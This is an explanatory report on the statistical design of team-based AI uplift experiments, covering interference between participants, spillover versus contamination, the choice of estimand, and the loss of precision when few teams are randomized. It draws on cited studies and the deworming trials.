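# Team-based AI uplift experiments: randomizing teams, spillover between participants, and the cost of having few teams

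## What these experiments measure and what they assume about their participants

An AI uplift experiment measures how much access to an artificial intelligence system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system (the AI arm) and the rest a stated alternative, often internet search alone (the comparison arm). They then set everyone the same task and score the results. Uplift is the change in performance that access causes, relative to that alternative. If the AI arm averages 62 points and a comparison arm with internet search averages 50, the estimated uplift is 12 points. It might well be smaller if the comparison arm had a good textbook and an expert to consult.

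The word "uplift" has no settled meaning in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, lists several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have used it for any increase in human performance. The UK AI Safety Institute tied the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt, and OpenAI has used it for the gap between one model version and the next. In this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative. Some studies find that access to AI does not improve performance, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

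Developers and governments want results from uplift experiments because these evaluations observe people, which tests of the AI system alone do not. A model may answer every question in a biology exam, but that doesn't show whether a person with little training could do anything with the answers. Judging misuse risk requires knowing how much further that person gets with the model than they would have without it. Rules increasingly rely on evaluations of some kind. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, reporting duties in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and the frameworks in which AI companies set their own risk thresholds.

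The field is small. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, covering 16 distinct studies. Fifteen were randomized trials with at least two arms. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, meaning what an attacker could do with a language model's help. Three will probably never be made public, for proprietary or security reasons. The interviewers approached 53 people, found many of them through referrals, and secured only one interviewee from an AI company, so these figures describe a network of acquaintances more than the whole field. An earlier version of the paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), came out in a RAND working-paper series that does not guarantee formal peer review.

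The median of 110 participants may be enough when people work individually, but in teams of five, 110 people make only 22 teams, or 11 per arm.

### Potential outcomes and randomization

Before a participant, Ana, is assigned to an arm, she has two potential outcomes: the score she would get with the AI system, Y(1), and the score she would get without it, Y(0). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this notation to Neyman in 1923. Ana's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she does the task in only one arm. Testing her twice does not solve this, because by the second test she has already practised. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, treat the same person at a later time as a different unit.

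Researchers can't observe how much AI access changes one person's score, but randomization lets them estimate the average change. Random assignment is independent of participants' potential outcomes, so the two arms are comparable in expectation, as *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* explains. This applies to skill and motivation, and also to traits that no one recorded. The AI arm's average score therefore estimates what the average would be if everyone had access, and the comparison arm's average estimates what it would be if no one did. If participants chose their own arm, the more motivated and technically able might choose the AI arm more often, and their existing advantage would look like uplift.

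Randomization balances the arms only in expectation, so any single draw can put most of the able people in one arm by chance. A confidence interval accounts for this possible imbalance, and it must be wider when a study has few independent units.

### The no-interference assumption

Writing Ana's score with the AI system as a single number, Y(1), assumes that the score does not depend on who else has the system. In 1958 the statistician David Cox stated the requirement that the result for one unit be the same however treatments are assigned to the other units. *The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA)*, a web essay on the history of the idea, reproduces the passage. Cox thought that physically distinct units often meet this requirement automatically, but he expected difficulties where units are in contact.

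In 1980 Donald Rubin gave the assumption its present name, the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It has two parts:

- **No interference.** One participant's potential outcomes do not depend on other participants' assignments.
- **One version of the treatment.** "Access to the AI system" means the same thing for everyone who has it, at least as far as the score is concerned.

An uplift study can easily violate the assumption that all treated participants get the same version of the treatment. If a provider updates the model halfway through, and some participants use the old model and others the new one, Y(1) no longer refers to a single outcome. That problem is serious and has its own literature. This report focuses on interference because teams violate the no-interference assumption almost by definition. People form teams so that one member's work will help another's.

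Random assignment does not prevent spillover between participants. The web essay concludes that random assignment subsumes SUTVA, citing a textbook passage by Jeffrey Wooldridge, but that passage is about random *sampling*, not random assignment. If a coin toss gives Ana the AI system, she can still email the results to a teammate.

Support for the assumption that participants do not affect one another comes from knowledge of the setting and a design that makes the assumption believable. Agricultural researchers, for example, left unfertilized strips between their plots so that fertilizer from one would not leach into the next. An experiment could also test for interference directly. Imbens and Rubin imagine pairs of people, each pair in its own room, with one person in each pair chosen to take a pill. The pill is aspirin in half the rooms and a placebo in the other half. If the people who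 took nothing have milder headaches in the aspirin rooms, perhaps because their roommates complain less, there is interference within pairs. But this test still assumes that no room affects another. Much of the design of team experiments consists of finding groups for which that assumption is easier to believe.

### Two teammates, four assignments

Suppose Ana works with one teammate, Ben. The AI system can be given to neither of them, only Ana, only Ben, or both, so each person has four potential outcomes instead of two. These four outcomes allow six pairwise comparisons. In an invented example, Ana would score 40 points if neither has access, 60 if only she does, 50 if only Ben does (because he passes on some of what he learns), and 65 if both do.

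| Ana's scores compared | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 40 | 20 | Ana gets access; Ben has none |
| 65 − 50 | 15 | Ana gets access; Ben already has it |
| 50 − 40 | 10 | Ben gets access; Ana has none |
| 65 − 60 | 5 | Ben gets access; Ana already has it |
| 65 − 40 | 25 | Both get access |
| 60 − 50 | 10 | Access moves from Ben to Ana |

All six are legitimate causal effects, and any of them could be reported as "the effect of AI". A team of five has 2⁵ = 32 joint assignments, so each member has 32 potential outcomes and 496 possible pairwise differences. Without interference, Ana's four scores would reduce to two, and the first two rows would agree.

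The ambiguity affects the estimates as well as the vocabulary. Suppose Ben's scores follow the same pattern as Ana's, and a study recruits many pairs like them. If the researchers give access to one randomly chosen member of every pair, the AI arm averages 60, the comparison arm averages 50, and the estimated uplift is 10. If they toss a separate coin for each person, the four combinations of access within a pair are equally common, the arms average 62.5 and 45, and the estimate is 17.5. If they give access to both members of a pair or to neither, the estimate is 25. The estimate changes with the method of assignment, even though the people, the model and the task stay the same. Rubin's 1986 wording of SUTVA, quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020), rules this out by requiring that a unit's outcome under a treatment be the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment".

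The Moving to Opportunity experiment shows how misleading the result can be. The US housing department randomly offered some families in poor neighbourhoods help to move away. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) recounts Michael Sobel's objection that many participants probably knew one another, so a family's departure could leave its former neighbours with less support. Sobel showed that the usual comparison of arms then estimates the average effect of the offer on the families that received it, minus the average effect on the other families of having people leave. This difference could be positive even if both effects were harmful. In the example of Ana and Ben, both effects are positive. When one member of each pair has access, the study reports the effect on that member minus the effect on the partner, or (60 − 40) − (50 − 40) =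 10.

### Spillover, contamination and plain similarity

Spillover is an effect of AI access that reaches someone without access through other participants, as it reaches Ana through Ben. It can travel as advice, a shared file or a piece of equipment that someone has already set up correctly. Contamination occurs when a comparison participant breaks the rules by using an AI system directly, for instance by opening a chatbot on a phone. Paskov and colleagues make the same distinction, but older trial papers often use "contamination" for both, so readers have to check which one an author means.

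Contamination is sometimes hard to separate from spillover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of comparison participants who hear about the tool from colleagues in the AI arm and start using it themselves. This is contamination because they use the tool directly, even though it began with a conversation. The distinction matters when researchers choose remedies, since blocking chatbot websites stops contamination but doesn't stop participants from talking to each other.

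Contamination can occur without interference. If Ben would open the chatbot on his phone regardless of Ana's assignment, her assignment does not affect his score. The experiment still gives a sound estimate of the effect of *offering* access, but the contrast between the arms is weaker because the comparison arm is no longer working with internet search alone. One of the interviewed experts expected this kind of cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where people without the drug probably cannot get hold of it. But Imbens and Rubin recall that patients in some early AIDS trials shared their assigned drugs with one another in the hope of avoiding placebos.

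Teammates can also resemble each other without any AI help passing between them. They may have had the same training, or they may share a good supervisor or a broken instrument. This correlation has much milder consequences than spillover. Suppose four people would score 70, 70, 30 and 30 without AI, and access adds exactly 10 points to the score of whoever has it without affecting anyone else. Two of the four are randomly assigned to the AI arm. Of the six possible draws, four put one strong and one weak person in each arm and give an estimate of exactly 10. One draw puts both strong people in the AI arm and gives 50, and one puts both weak people there and gives −30. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all six draws equals the true effect of 10.

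If the two strong people instead form one team and the two weak people another, and one whole team is drawn for the AI arm, there are only two possible assignments, and the estimate is either 50 or −30. The average is still the true effect of 10, so the estimate is still unbiased, but every possible run of the experiment misses the truth by 40 points. Because the experiment has four people but only two units to randomize, an analyst who treats the four as independent will report far too much precision, and more careful scoring can't correct that error. The intraclass correlation and the design effect, introduced later, measure the loss of precision.

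Adding teams reduces that kind of uncertainty but does not remove the bias from spillover. A study of ten thousand pairs with one AI user in each would produce a precise estimate of about 10 points, even though the effect of giving the whole team access is 25 points.

### The order of decisions

Each choice in a team experiment limits the next one, so the order matters.

1. Decide whose uplift is in question: a person's, a team member's or a whole team's. This fixes the estimand, the exact quantity that the study sets out to estimate, and determines whether spillover is a nuisance or part of the effect.
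2. Trace the routes by which AI help could travel, including friendships and equipment that cross team lines. The aim is to find groups between which little or nothing passes.
3. Count how many such groups the budget will stretch to, and work out how small an effect that number could detect. Sometimes the honest answer is that the study is not worth running in this form.
4. Choose what to randomize, and whether to vary the share of members with access so that the study can measure spillover as well as avoid it. Nobody can add that variation afterwards.
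5. Set the rules for recruitment, contact and AI use, and decide how to detect breaches.
6. Write down the analysis before the scores arrive, with the randomized unit at its centre. If the draw was between 22 teams, the uncertainty has to come from 22 teams, however many people were in the room.

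## Deciding whose uplift to measure: a person, a member of a team, or a team

An experiment on people who work alone measures what AI does for such people, and whether that is the right quantity to measure depends on whom the participants represent. In misuse research, this depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker and the attacker's aims and resources. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers had lone or mostly isolated attackers in mind, so they kept their participants apart. They note that uplift in a group setting also matters if the threat model concerns groups or institutions, and they think the right choice depends on the threat.

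They would base the measure of success on the same description. For a low-skilled lone actor, it may be enough to measure whether the person finishes the task within a set time, but if the actor needs a certain quantity of a product, the experiment should measure yield.

Many studies skip this step. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that the threat models behind misuse studies are often under-specified. One expert warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on untested pathways. The warning also applies to group structure, because a null result among novices working alone is weak evidence about five people who divide the work.

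Three estimands cover most of the threats that come up:

- The effect on a lone actor compares one person working alone with AI and one person working alone without it.
- The effect of one AI user in a team compares a team in which a single member has AI and a team in which nobody does.
- The effect of full access compares a team in which every member has AI and a team in which nobody does.

None of the six comparisons in the example of Ana and Ben measures a lone-actor effect, because Ben is present in all of them. Ana gains 20 points when only she has access, but even that gain might be 30 or 5 points if she had no teammate.

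The two team estimands need more detail. If only one member uses AI, researchers have to choose which one. Suppose a job has several stages that must all succeed, and AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success at the stage where it is used. The team's overall chance of success rises by a ninth if that stage succeeds 90% of the time without AI, but doubles if it succeeds only 10% of the time. A real group would presumably give the AI system to the member who was stuck, so picking the user at random may understate the threat.

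Giving a team full access to AI can mean several things. The team might share one AI system in a common chat, or each member might have a separate account. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares an AI facilitator that writes to the whole group with one that writes to members individually. Participants preferred the group version, and some who received private messages complained that everyone was getting different responses. The timing of access also matters. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports an experiment with 148 teams in which some had AI while searching for ideas, some while choosing among them, and some throughout.

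### Two teams of four

Suppose a team of four solves a problem if any member solves it. Each member has a 5% chance of solving it without AI and a 7.5% chance with AI, and members succeed or fail independently. The team fails only if all four members fail, so its chance of success without AI is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With one AI user it is 1 − (0.95³ × 0.925), or 20.7%, and with four it is 1 − 0.925⁴, or 26.8%.

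The same AI system multiplies a lone actor's chance by 1.5, the one-user team's by 1.12 and the full-access team's by 1.44. The gains are 2.5, 2.1 and 8.2 percentage points, so the full-access team gains the most by that measure. A reader given only the lone actor's 1.5-fold increase or only the full-access team's 8.2-point gain would misjudge the effect on at least one of the others.

A team's job might have four stages, one per member, all of which must succeed. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each stage by 1.2 and the stages are independent, it multiplies the team's chance by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. The right-hand column below assumes a 50% chance of success at each stage without AI.

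| Who has AI | Any member's success is enough | All four stages must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| One member | 20.7% | 7.5% |
| All four members | 26.8% | 13.0% |

A study that tested individuals on a single stage would measure a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. A small study could easily miss this seemingly modest increase, even though the full-access team's chance of success has more than doubled.

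Where the 1.2 was measured determines how much the second calculation relies on the stages being independent. If researchers record how often teams pass each stage *after passing the earlier ones*, multiplying those rates gives the team's chance of passing them all, even if the stages aren't independent. Testing separate people on separate stages is cheaper, but it requires assuming that someone who starts from a teammate's real output does as well as someone who starts from a clean set of materials.

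Sharing within the team changes the answers to both examples, partly because it spreads the benefit. Suppose the only AI user passes on half of her gain, so each teammate's chance rises from 5% to 6.25% in the first task and from 50% to 55% in the second. The team then succeeds 23.8% of the time instead of 20.7% in the first task, and 10.0% instead of 7.5% in the second. If she passes on all of her gain, the team does as well as one with four AI users.

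Sharing can also make members succeed or fail together. In the first task, where the team benefits from four separate tries, AI could therefore improve every member's chance of success and still lower the team's. If all four members adopt the same AI-written plan, and the plan works for everybody or nobody, the team has one try with a 7.5% chance. With no AI and four independent attempts, it would have an 18.5% chance. Even two independent attempts at 7.5% would give only 14.4%.

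In the second task, a team is more likely to succeed when its stages tend to succeed or fail together. If the four stages always all succeeded or all failed, a team with full access would succeed 60% of the time instead of 13%. But a team without AI whose stages were just as closely linked would succeed 50% of the time, so the uplift would shrink from 2.07-fold to 1.2-fold.

Real teams fall between these extremes. Teams without AI also swap plans, so calculating a team's uplift from individual success rates requires knowing how much members share in both arms.

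### When sharing belongs to the treatment

If the question is about teams, sharing within a team that has AI is part of the treatment. A real group would let its AI user tell the others what she had learned, so researchers who forbade this would be studying a less realistic and probably less capable group than the one in their threat model. They should let members talk, and perhaps record how the advice spreads, but they have no reason to subtract the effect of sharing.

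If the question concerns individuals, the same conversation biases the estimate. AI advice that reaches a comparison participant is spillover, and it shrinks the gap between the arms. Sharing between two AI users can make the AI arm look better than it should, because each score then includes help that a lone actor would not have.

Advice that passes from an AI team to a comparison team is a problem under all three estimands, so a study that lets teammates talk freely should still limit talk between AI teams and comparison teams.

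### One product or several scores

A group's threat usually comes from what its members make together, so the natural outcome to measure for either team estimand is a joint product, such as one plan or one working piece of software. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, that randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each person or pair submitted one solution to a real product problem, so the 482 people in pairs produced 241 solutions. Expert evaluators who did not know the condition scored each solution. In a RAND exercise, experts likewise scored one written plan from each team.

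When team members produce a single joint product, the experiment can measure results only for the team as a whole. Giving the team a second task can show whether its first result was a fluke, but the experiment still has the same number of teams.

Scoring members individually doesn't increase the number of teams either, and it doesn't measure the team's performance. A member's score on her part of the work also reflects what her teammates told her. A test she takes alone afterwards measures what she learned, which may be very little if a teammate did the hard part. Adding up members' scores to get the team's performance assumes that their contributions simply add together, as in a tug of war, which isn't true of many tasks.

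Individual and sub-task scores are still worth collecting in a team study. They can show which stage stopped the team, whether members without AI improved, and whether one person did everything. Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended scoring sub-tasks for a similar reason, because the scores can show how far people got on a complex task that almost everyone fails. For a team estimand, it is sensible to use a joint product as the main outcome and individual and sub-task scores to explain it. A study with a lone-actor estimand should have no teams and use individual scores as the main outcome.

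Some effects of AI can only be measured in groups. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 281 live groups, with 1,475 members in total, to four kinds of facilitation, one of them by a language model. The groups had to choose a city for a sporting event in a "hidden profile" task, where members hold different pieces of information and have to pool them to find the best option. The AI facilitator increased the amount of information that groups shared, mainly by drawing in the least engaged members, though more sharing does not necessarily lead to a better choice. A study of people working alone could not have found this effect because they would have had no one to share information with.

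### When individual results predict team results

Individual experiments are cheaper than team experiments, but whether their results apply to teams depends partly on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine, and *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) summarises three of his types. In a *disjunctive* task, such as proving a theorem, the team does as well as its best member. In a *conjunctive* task, such as running an assembly line, it does as well as its worst member. In an *additive* task, the team's performance is the sum of its members' contributions. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, includes a *compensatory* type, in which the group averages its members' judgements, so some of their errors cancel out.

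The team that needs one success has a disjunctive task, and the team with four stages has a conjunctive one. Researchers who know the type at least know which individual result to look at. The AI arm's average score matters less than how often AI helps someone do outstandingly well if the task is disjunctive, and less than whether AI improves the weakest member's performance if it is conjunctive.

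Steiner's types describe what a group could achieve. Groups often achieve less because they lose effort and information in coordinating. Psychologists call this process loss. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment that compared pairs with individuals. On tasks other than the most complex one, identifying species, pairs and individuals showed no clear or consistent difference in accuracy.

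A disjunctive task also requires the team to recognise its best answer, which the first worked example assumed it could do. If nobody can tell a success from a failure and the team picks one of its four attempts at random, its chance of success drops from 18.5% to 5% without AI, and from 26.8% to 7.5% with full access. The Procter & Gamble participants had to choose one of five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The AI users' chosen ideas were still better on average because they had better ideas to choose from. Where only the single best attempt counts, choosing less well could cancel much of the gain from AI.

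The best-known evidence that a group's performance depends on more than its members' individual abilities comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, and groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in group scores in their first study and 44% in their second. This factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence.

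In one of their comparisons, 63 people did an architectural design task alone, and intelligence predicted performance (a correlation of 0.33). Among groups doing the same task, members' average intelligence did not significantly predict the group's performance (0.18).

However, the data are compatible with intelligence mattering equally in both settings. A standard test of the difference between those two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.3, even on the generous assumption that all 152 groups in the second study did the task. An uplift study would also score people on the same task that the team has to do, and those scores might predict much better than a general trait like intelligence.

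Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the case for the factor and argued that there was not yet enough evidence to conclude that it exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. An uplift researcher doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a team's result could depend on how its members work together even if no single factor underlies performance on every task.

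Experiments that gave AI to teams are a more direct test. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than individuals without it. Pairs scored 0.245 higher than that same baseline without AI and 0.39 higher with it, so the estimated effect of AI on pairs was about 0.15, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* cites the experiment as having found no significant difference between teams with and without AI. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from −0.10 to 0.39, so AI may have done nothing for the pairs, or it may have helped them as much as it helped individuals.

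Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, came closest to testing one AI user against full access. They randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to have no AI, one GPT-4 account for the whole team, or one account per member. On a ten-point scale, judges gave the teams' work average scores of 5.59, 5.99 and 5.97. One shared account therefore improved the work, with no detectable further gain from giving every member an account. The interval for the difference between the two AI conditions runs from −0.30 to 0.17, so there could still be a further gain, but it would be less than half as large as the gain from the shared account.

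In this experiment, at least, sharing seems to have made one account about as useful as several. But a shared account differs slightly from private access for one member, because the whole team can use it together. Li and colleagues also found that teams did better when one or a few members wrote most of the prompts. Nobody assigned teams to work that way, so those teams may have done better just because they were better organised.

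Li and colleagues point out that AI explained only 2–4% of the variation in their teams' performance, against 20–60% in studies of individuals. This comparison is suggestive at best, because those studies used other tasks and other people, and the percentage depends on how much participants differ in the first place. Li and colleagues can't measure AI's effect on individuals with their own data, because all 139 participants who worked alone had AI. Those participants were also in a second experiment instead of being randomized alongside the teams.

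A threat model may also call for comparing a lone person with AI to a team without it. If AI lets one person do what used to take several, it increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, even if it helps existing groups only a little. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI scored at least as well as pairs without it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, individuals with AI scored lower than human-only teams, 5.22 against 5.59, but finished much faster. The difference in scores was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is not very reliable, because people chose how long to work after learning whether they would be alone, and those who worked longer may have been more able or more motivated. A study making this comparison should fix the working time in advance and also report person-hours, since four people working for an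 hour put in four times as much labour as one.

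## How AI help reaches the comparison group and biases the result

AI help can cross from one arm to the other by several routes, most of which involve ordinary behaviour. Paskov and colleagues report that the risk is greatest in close-knit settings where people exchange information, such as classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes. They also describe a trade-off in which longer and more realistic studies give AI help more opportunity to spread.

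### The routes

Conversation is the most obvious way for AI help to reach the comparison group secondhand. An AI user mentions over lunch which step people tend to get wrong, or a comparison participant who is stuck asks what worked for somebody else. Even one sentence can help a lot if it reveals that one of two approaches won't work. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting safety evaluations of AI models and include some notes on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. They warn that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task.

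Copied work can pass on more AI help than a conversation between participants does. Someone who receives an AI user's protocol, code or written plan gets the product of perhaps an hour's prompting, without having to remember or even understand it. Participants can also send files at any hour, and each recipient can forward them, so one shared file could reach the whole comparison arm.

In a shared room, a participant can learn something about the method just by watching a neighbour lay out the work in a certain order or walk over to a particular instrument. This can happen only while both people are there, and it reveals only what is visible, so it probably matters more for practical tasks than for written ones.

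Shared accounts and workspaces can pass AI help to comparison participants even when they and the AI users work at different times. AI output can sit in a common folder for weeks before a comparison participant opens it, and a shared login may expose an AI user's entire chat history. The login allows both spillover, which is reading those chats, and contamination, which is typing a new prompt. The participant's score won't show which one happened.

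Participants who have never met can still affect each other through shared materials and equipment. An AI user who leaves an instrument correctly adjusted helps the next person, and one who makes a mistake with it can harm the next person's work. McCaslin and colleagues note that limited resources may force participants to share specialised equipment, such as a laboratory hood (an enclosed, ventilated workspace). One participant can contaminate the hood and compromise the samples of the people who use it afterwards. This would affect individual scores even in a study without AI. If AI access changes how often people contaminate the hood, it also creates interference between the arms.

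Staff can also spread AI help to the comparison group. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues had experts assist stuck participants in either arm. An expert who has just watched an AI user solve a problem could easily pass the solution on to a comparison participant without noticing.

Participants who already know each other can use most of these routes more easily. Members of one laboratory or class already have group chats, shared folders and a habit of asking each other for help. McCaslin and colleagues warn that recruiting everyone from one organisation, or from groups who already know each other, may lead participants to help one another in a study meant to measure individual performance. All ten participants at Los Alamos had the same employer. The researchers kept them apart while they worked, which prevented them from watching or talking to each other in the laboratory.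 But the task took about three days, so they could still have talked in the evenings.

### How sharing shrinks the measured effect

Suppose the comparison arm would average μ points if nobody in the study had AI, and that access raises a person's score by τ points on average. The AI arm then averages μ + τ. If a share s of the effect reaches the comparison participants, they average μ + sτ instead of μ. The study measures the difference:

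(μ + τ) − (μ + sτ) = (1 − s)τ

With a true effect of 10 points and s = 0.4, the measured difference is 6 points. The same formula applies to the pairs in which only Ana or only Ben had access. Access added 20 points for the user and 10 for the partner, so s was 0.5 and the study measured a difference of 10.

The formula uses averages, so the result is the same whether every comparison participant gains 4 points or 40% of them copy everything and gain the full 10. The share s is the share of the *effect on the score* that reaches the comparison group, which may be very different from the share of the information that does. If the whole difficulty lies in one step, a short remark about that step could bring s close to 1, while ten pages of AI-written background might leave it at zero.

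If AI raises the success rate on a pass-or-fail task from 20% to 60% and s is 0.4, sharing raises the comparison arm's success rate to 36%. The study then measures a gain of 24 percentage points instead of 40, or a 1.7-fold improvement instead of a threefold one.

Researchers could correct the bias by dividing the measured difference by 1 − s if they knew s, but they can't work it out from the averages of the two arms. A measured difference of 6 points could come from a true effect of 6 with no sharing, a true effect of 10 with s = 0.4, or a true effect of 30 with s = 0.8. A difference of zero could mean that the AI system didn't help, or that it helped a lot and both arms benefited equally.

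Sharing may also grow during a study. If s rises from 0.1 in the first week to 0.5 in the fifth, a constant true effect of 10 points will appear to fall from 9 to 5. The gap shrinks because the comparison group is using the AI users' work, but a reader could conclude that AI mainly gives people a head start and that the others catch up by themselves.

The share can exceed 1, meaning that comparison participants gain more from the AI than its users do. Participants at Los Alamos complained that the AI system's answers were often too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the work down. A colleague who receives only the useful part skips the sifting. If AI gives its users a net gain of 10 points and their advice gives comparison participants 12, the study measures an effect of −2, and AI appears harmful.

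Bad advice also spreads. In early trials for the same pilot, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. If AI lowers its users' scores by 5 points and 40% of that harm reaches the comparison arm, the measured effect is −3 points. When s is between 0 and 1, sharing moves the estimate towards zero whether AI helps or harms.

### How AI users can make the effect look too large

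AI users can also make comparison participants do *worse* than they would have done in a study without AI, which widens the gap between the groups. For example, participants with AI might reach the later stages sooner and occupy the only suitable instrument, or take up more of the staff's time with questions because they are attempting more. Comparison participants then lose time waiting. If this lowers their scores by 3 points on average, the study would measure a true effect of 10 points as 13.

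Economists know this problem from job programmes. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, point out that such programmes typically worsen the outcomes of people who are not in them. If a trained applicant takes a vacancy that an untrained applicant in the comparison group would have filled, the training looks more effective than it is, because the comparison group has lost a job. An uplift study that pays a bonus only to the top scorers creates similar competition. This could affect how hard people try, though it would not affect the scores directly.

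Comparison participants may also get discouraged and stop trying. Researchers can rarely hide the assignment, because people can tell whether they are talking to an AI system. Someone who volunteered in the hope of using one may give up after seeing others progress faster with it. Disappointment over one's own assignment would be a problem even if other people's assignments had no effect, but it becomes interference when the AI users' progress makes it worse.

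In a study of lone actors, the gap can also widen from above, when AI users swap prompts and check one another's answers.

Let *a* be the average change in the AI arm's scores caused by other people's access to AI, and *b* the corresponding change in the comparison arm. The study measures τ + a − b, where τ is the true effect. The examples below assume a true effect of 10 points and a comparison arm that would average 50 if no one in the study had AI.

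| What other people's AI access does | AI arm | Comparison arm | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Comparison participants pick up 4 points of help | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Comparison participants lose 3 points | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Comparison participants gain 4 points and lose 3 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| AI users swap tips and gain 2 points | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Better-kept equipment adds 2 points for everyone | 62 | 52 | 10 |

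In the last row, both arms gain equally, so the difference between them still gives the effect of a person's own access, which is what a study of lone actors needs. But a laboratory where everyone had AI would keep its equipment in even better order, and its members would gain more than 10 points compared with a laboratory where nobody had it. The difference between the arms does not include this extra gain, which a study of whole teams with full access would want to count.

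### Arguing for a direction

Spillover can make an estimate of AI's benefit too low or too high. Shared advice lowers the estimate, but a queue at the only instrument or a demoralised comparison arm can raise it, so a positive result isn't necessarily safe. Researchers who call their estimate conservative should explain why queuing and demoralisation were absent or small in their study.

The same feature of an experiment can shrink or inflate the measured effect of AI. At Los Alamos, for example, experts helped participants. If AI users get stuck less often, the experts have more time for the comparison arm, and the measured effect shrinks. If AI users get further and run into harder problems, they may take up more of the experts' time, and the effect grows. Seeing others with AI discourages some comparison participants, which inflates the effect, but makes others work harder to prove that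 they can manage without it, which shrinks it. Friends have a reason to help each other when the bonus is for reaching a milestone, but not to share what they know when it is for coming first.

Which bias matters more depends on what the study is meant to show. In misuse research, a developer may want to show that a model adds little to what people can do with the internet. Shared advice is then the main worry, because it lowers the measured effect and gives false reassurance. Suppose the developer would add safeguards if the true effect were 10 points or more, and the study measures 6. Leaving aside sampling error and other kinds of interference, this result is reassuring only if there is good reason to think s was below 0.4. For a company that wants to show how much its product improves people's work, the main worry is that the comparison arm was held back.

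Evaluators can support these arguments with observations made during the study. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that they monitor participants' compliance, report what they did to limit such problems, record notable incidents and discuss how these may have affected the results. A log showing that nobody ever waited for an instrument is fairly good evidence against the queue explanation. Conversations between participants, especially after hours, are much harder to rule out.

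### Evidence from deworming

The best-known evidence that this kind of bias can be large comes from research on deworming. Intestinal worms spread through soil and water that infected people have contaminated, so treating one child lowers the risk for others nearby. Miguel and Kremer argued that earlier trials, which gave a deworming drug to some pupils in a school and a placebo to others, could underestimate the drug's benefit in two ways. The trials left out the benefit to untreated pupils, and they understated the benefit to treated pupils because the drug had also improved the health of the placebo group.

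One of those earlier trials found that heavy infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% in the placebo group. It's unclear how much of the 43% drop was spillover, because the trial had selected children with heavy infections, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

Miguel and Kremer studied a project that treated whole schools instead. It covered 75 primary schools in rural Kenya, with over 30,000 pupils, and phased in free treatment in three groups of 25. The first group began in 1998. Early in 1999, before the second group began, the researchers measured how many pupils had moderate or heavy infections:

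| Pupils | First group of schools | Second group, not yet treated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug when their school offered it | 24% | 51% | 27 points |
| Did not take it | 34% | 55% | 21 points |

The gap between treated and waiting schools was thus about three-quarters as large among pupils who missed the drug as among those who took it. A comparison within the treated schools would have found only the 10-point difference between 34% and 24%. Four of those points may not be due to the drug, because the same two kinds of pupils differed by 4 points in the schools that were still waiting for it.

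The three-quarters figure is uncertain. Nobody randomized which pupils within a school did not get the drug, so Miguel and Kremer describe their methods for this part as more tentative. The 34% also comes from at most 77 children. Their reported standard error gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 41 points for the 21-point gap.

The study later led to a public dispute. Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) repeated the original analysis in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, and Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) applied different statistical methods to the same data in a companion paper with the same main title. Medical Xpress reported in *Educational benefits of deworming children questioned by re-analysis of flagship study* (2015) that the work corrected earlier errors and led the researchers to question whether deworming had increased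 school attendance.

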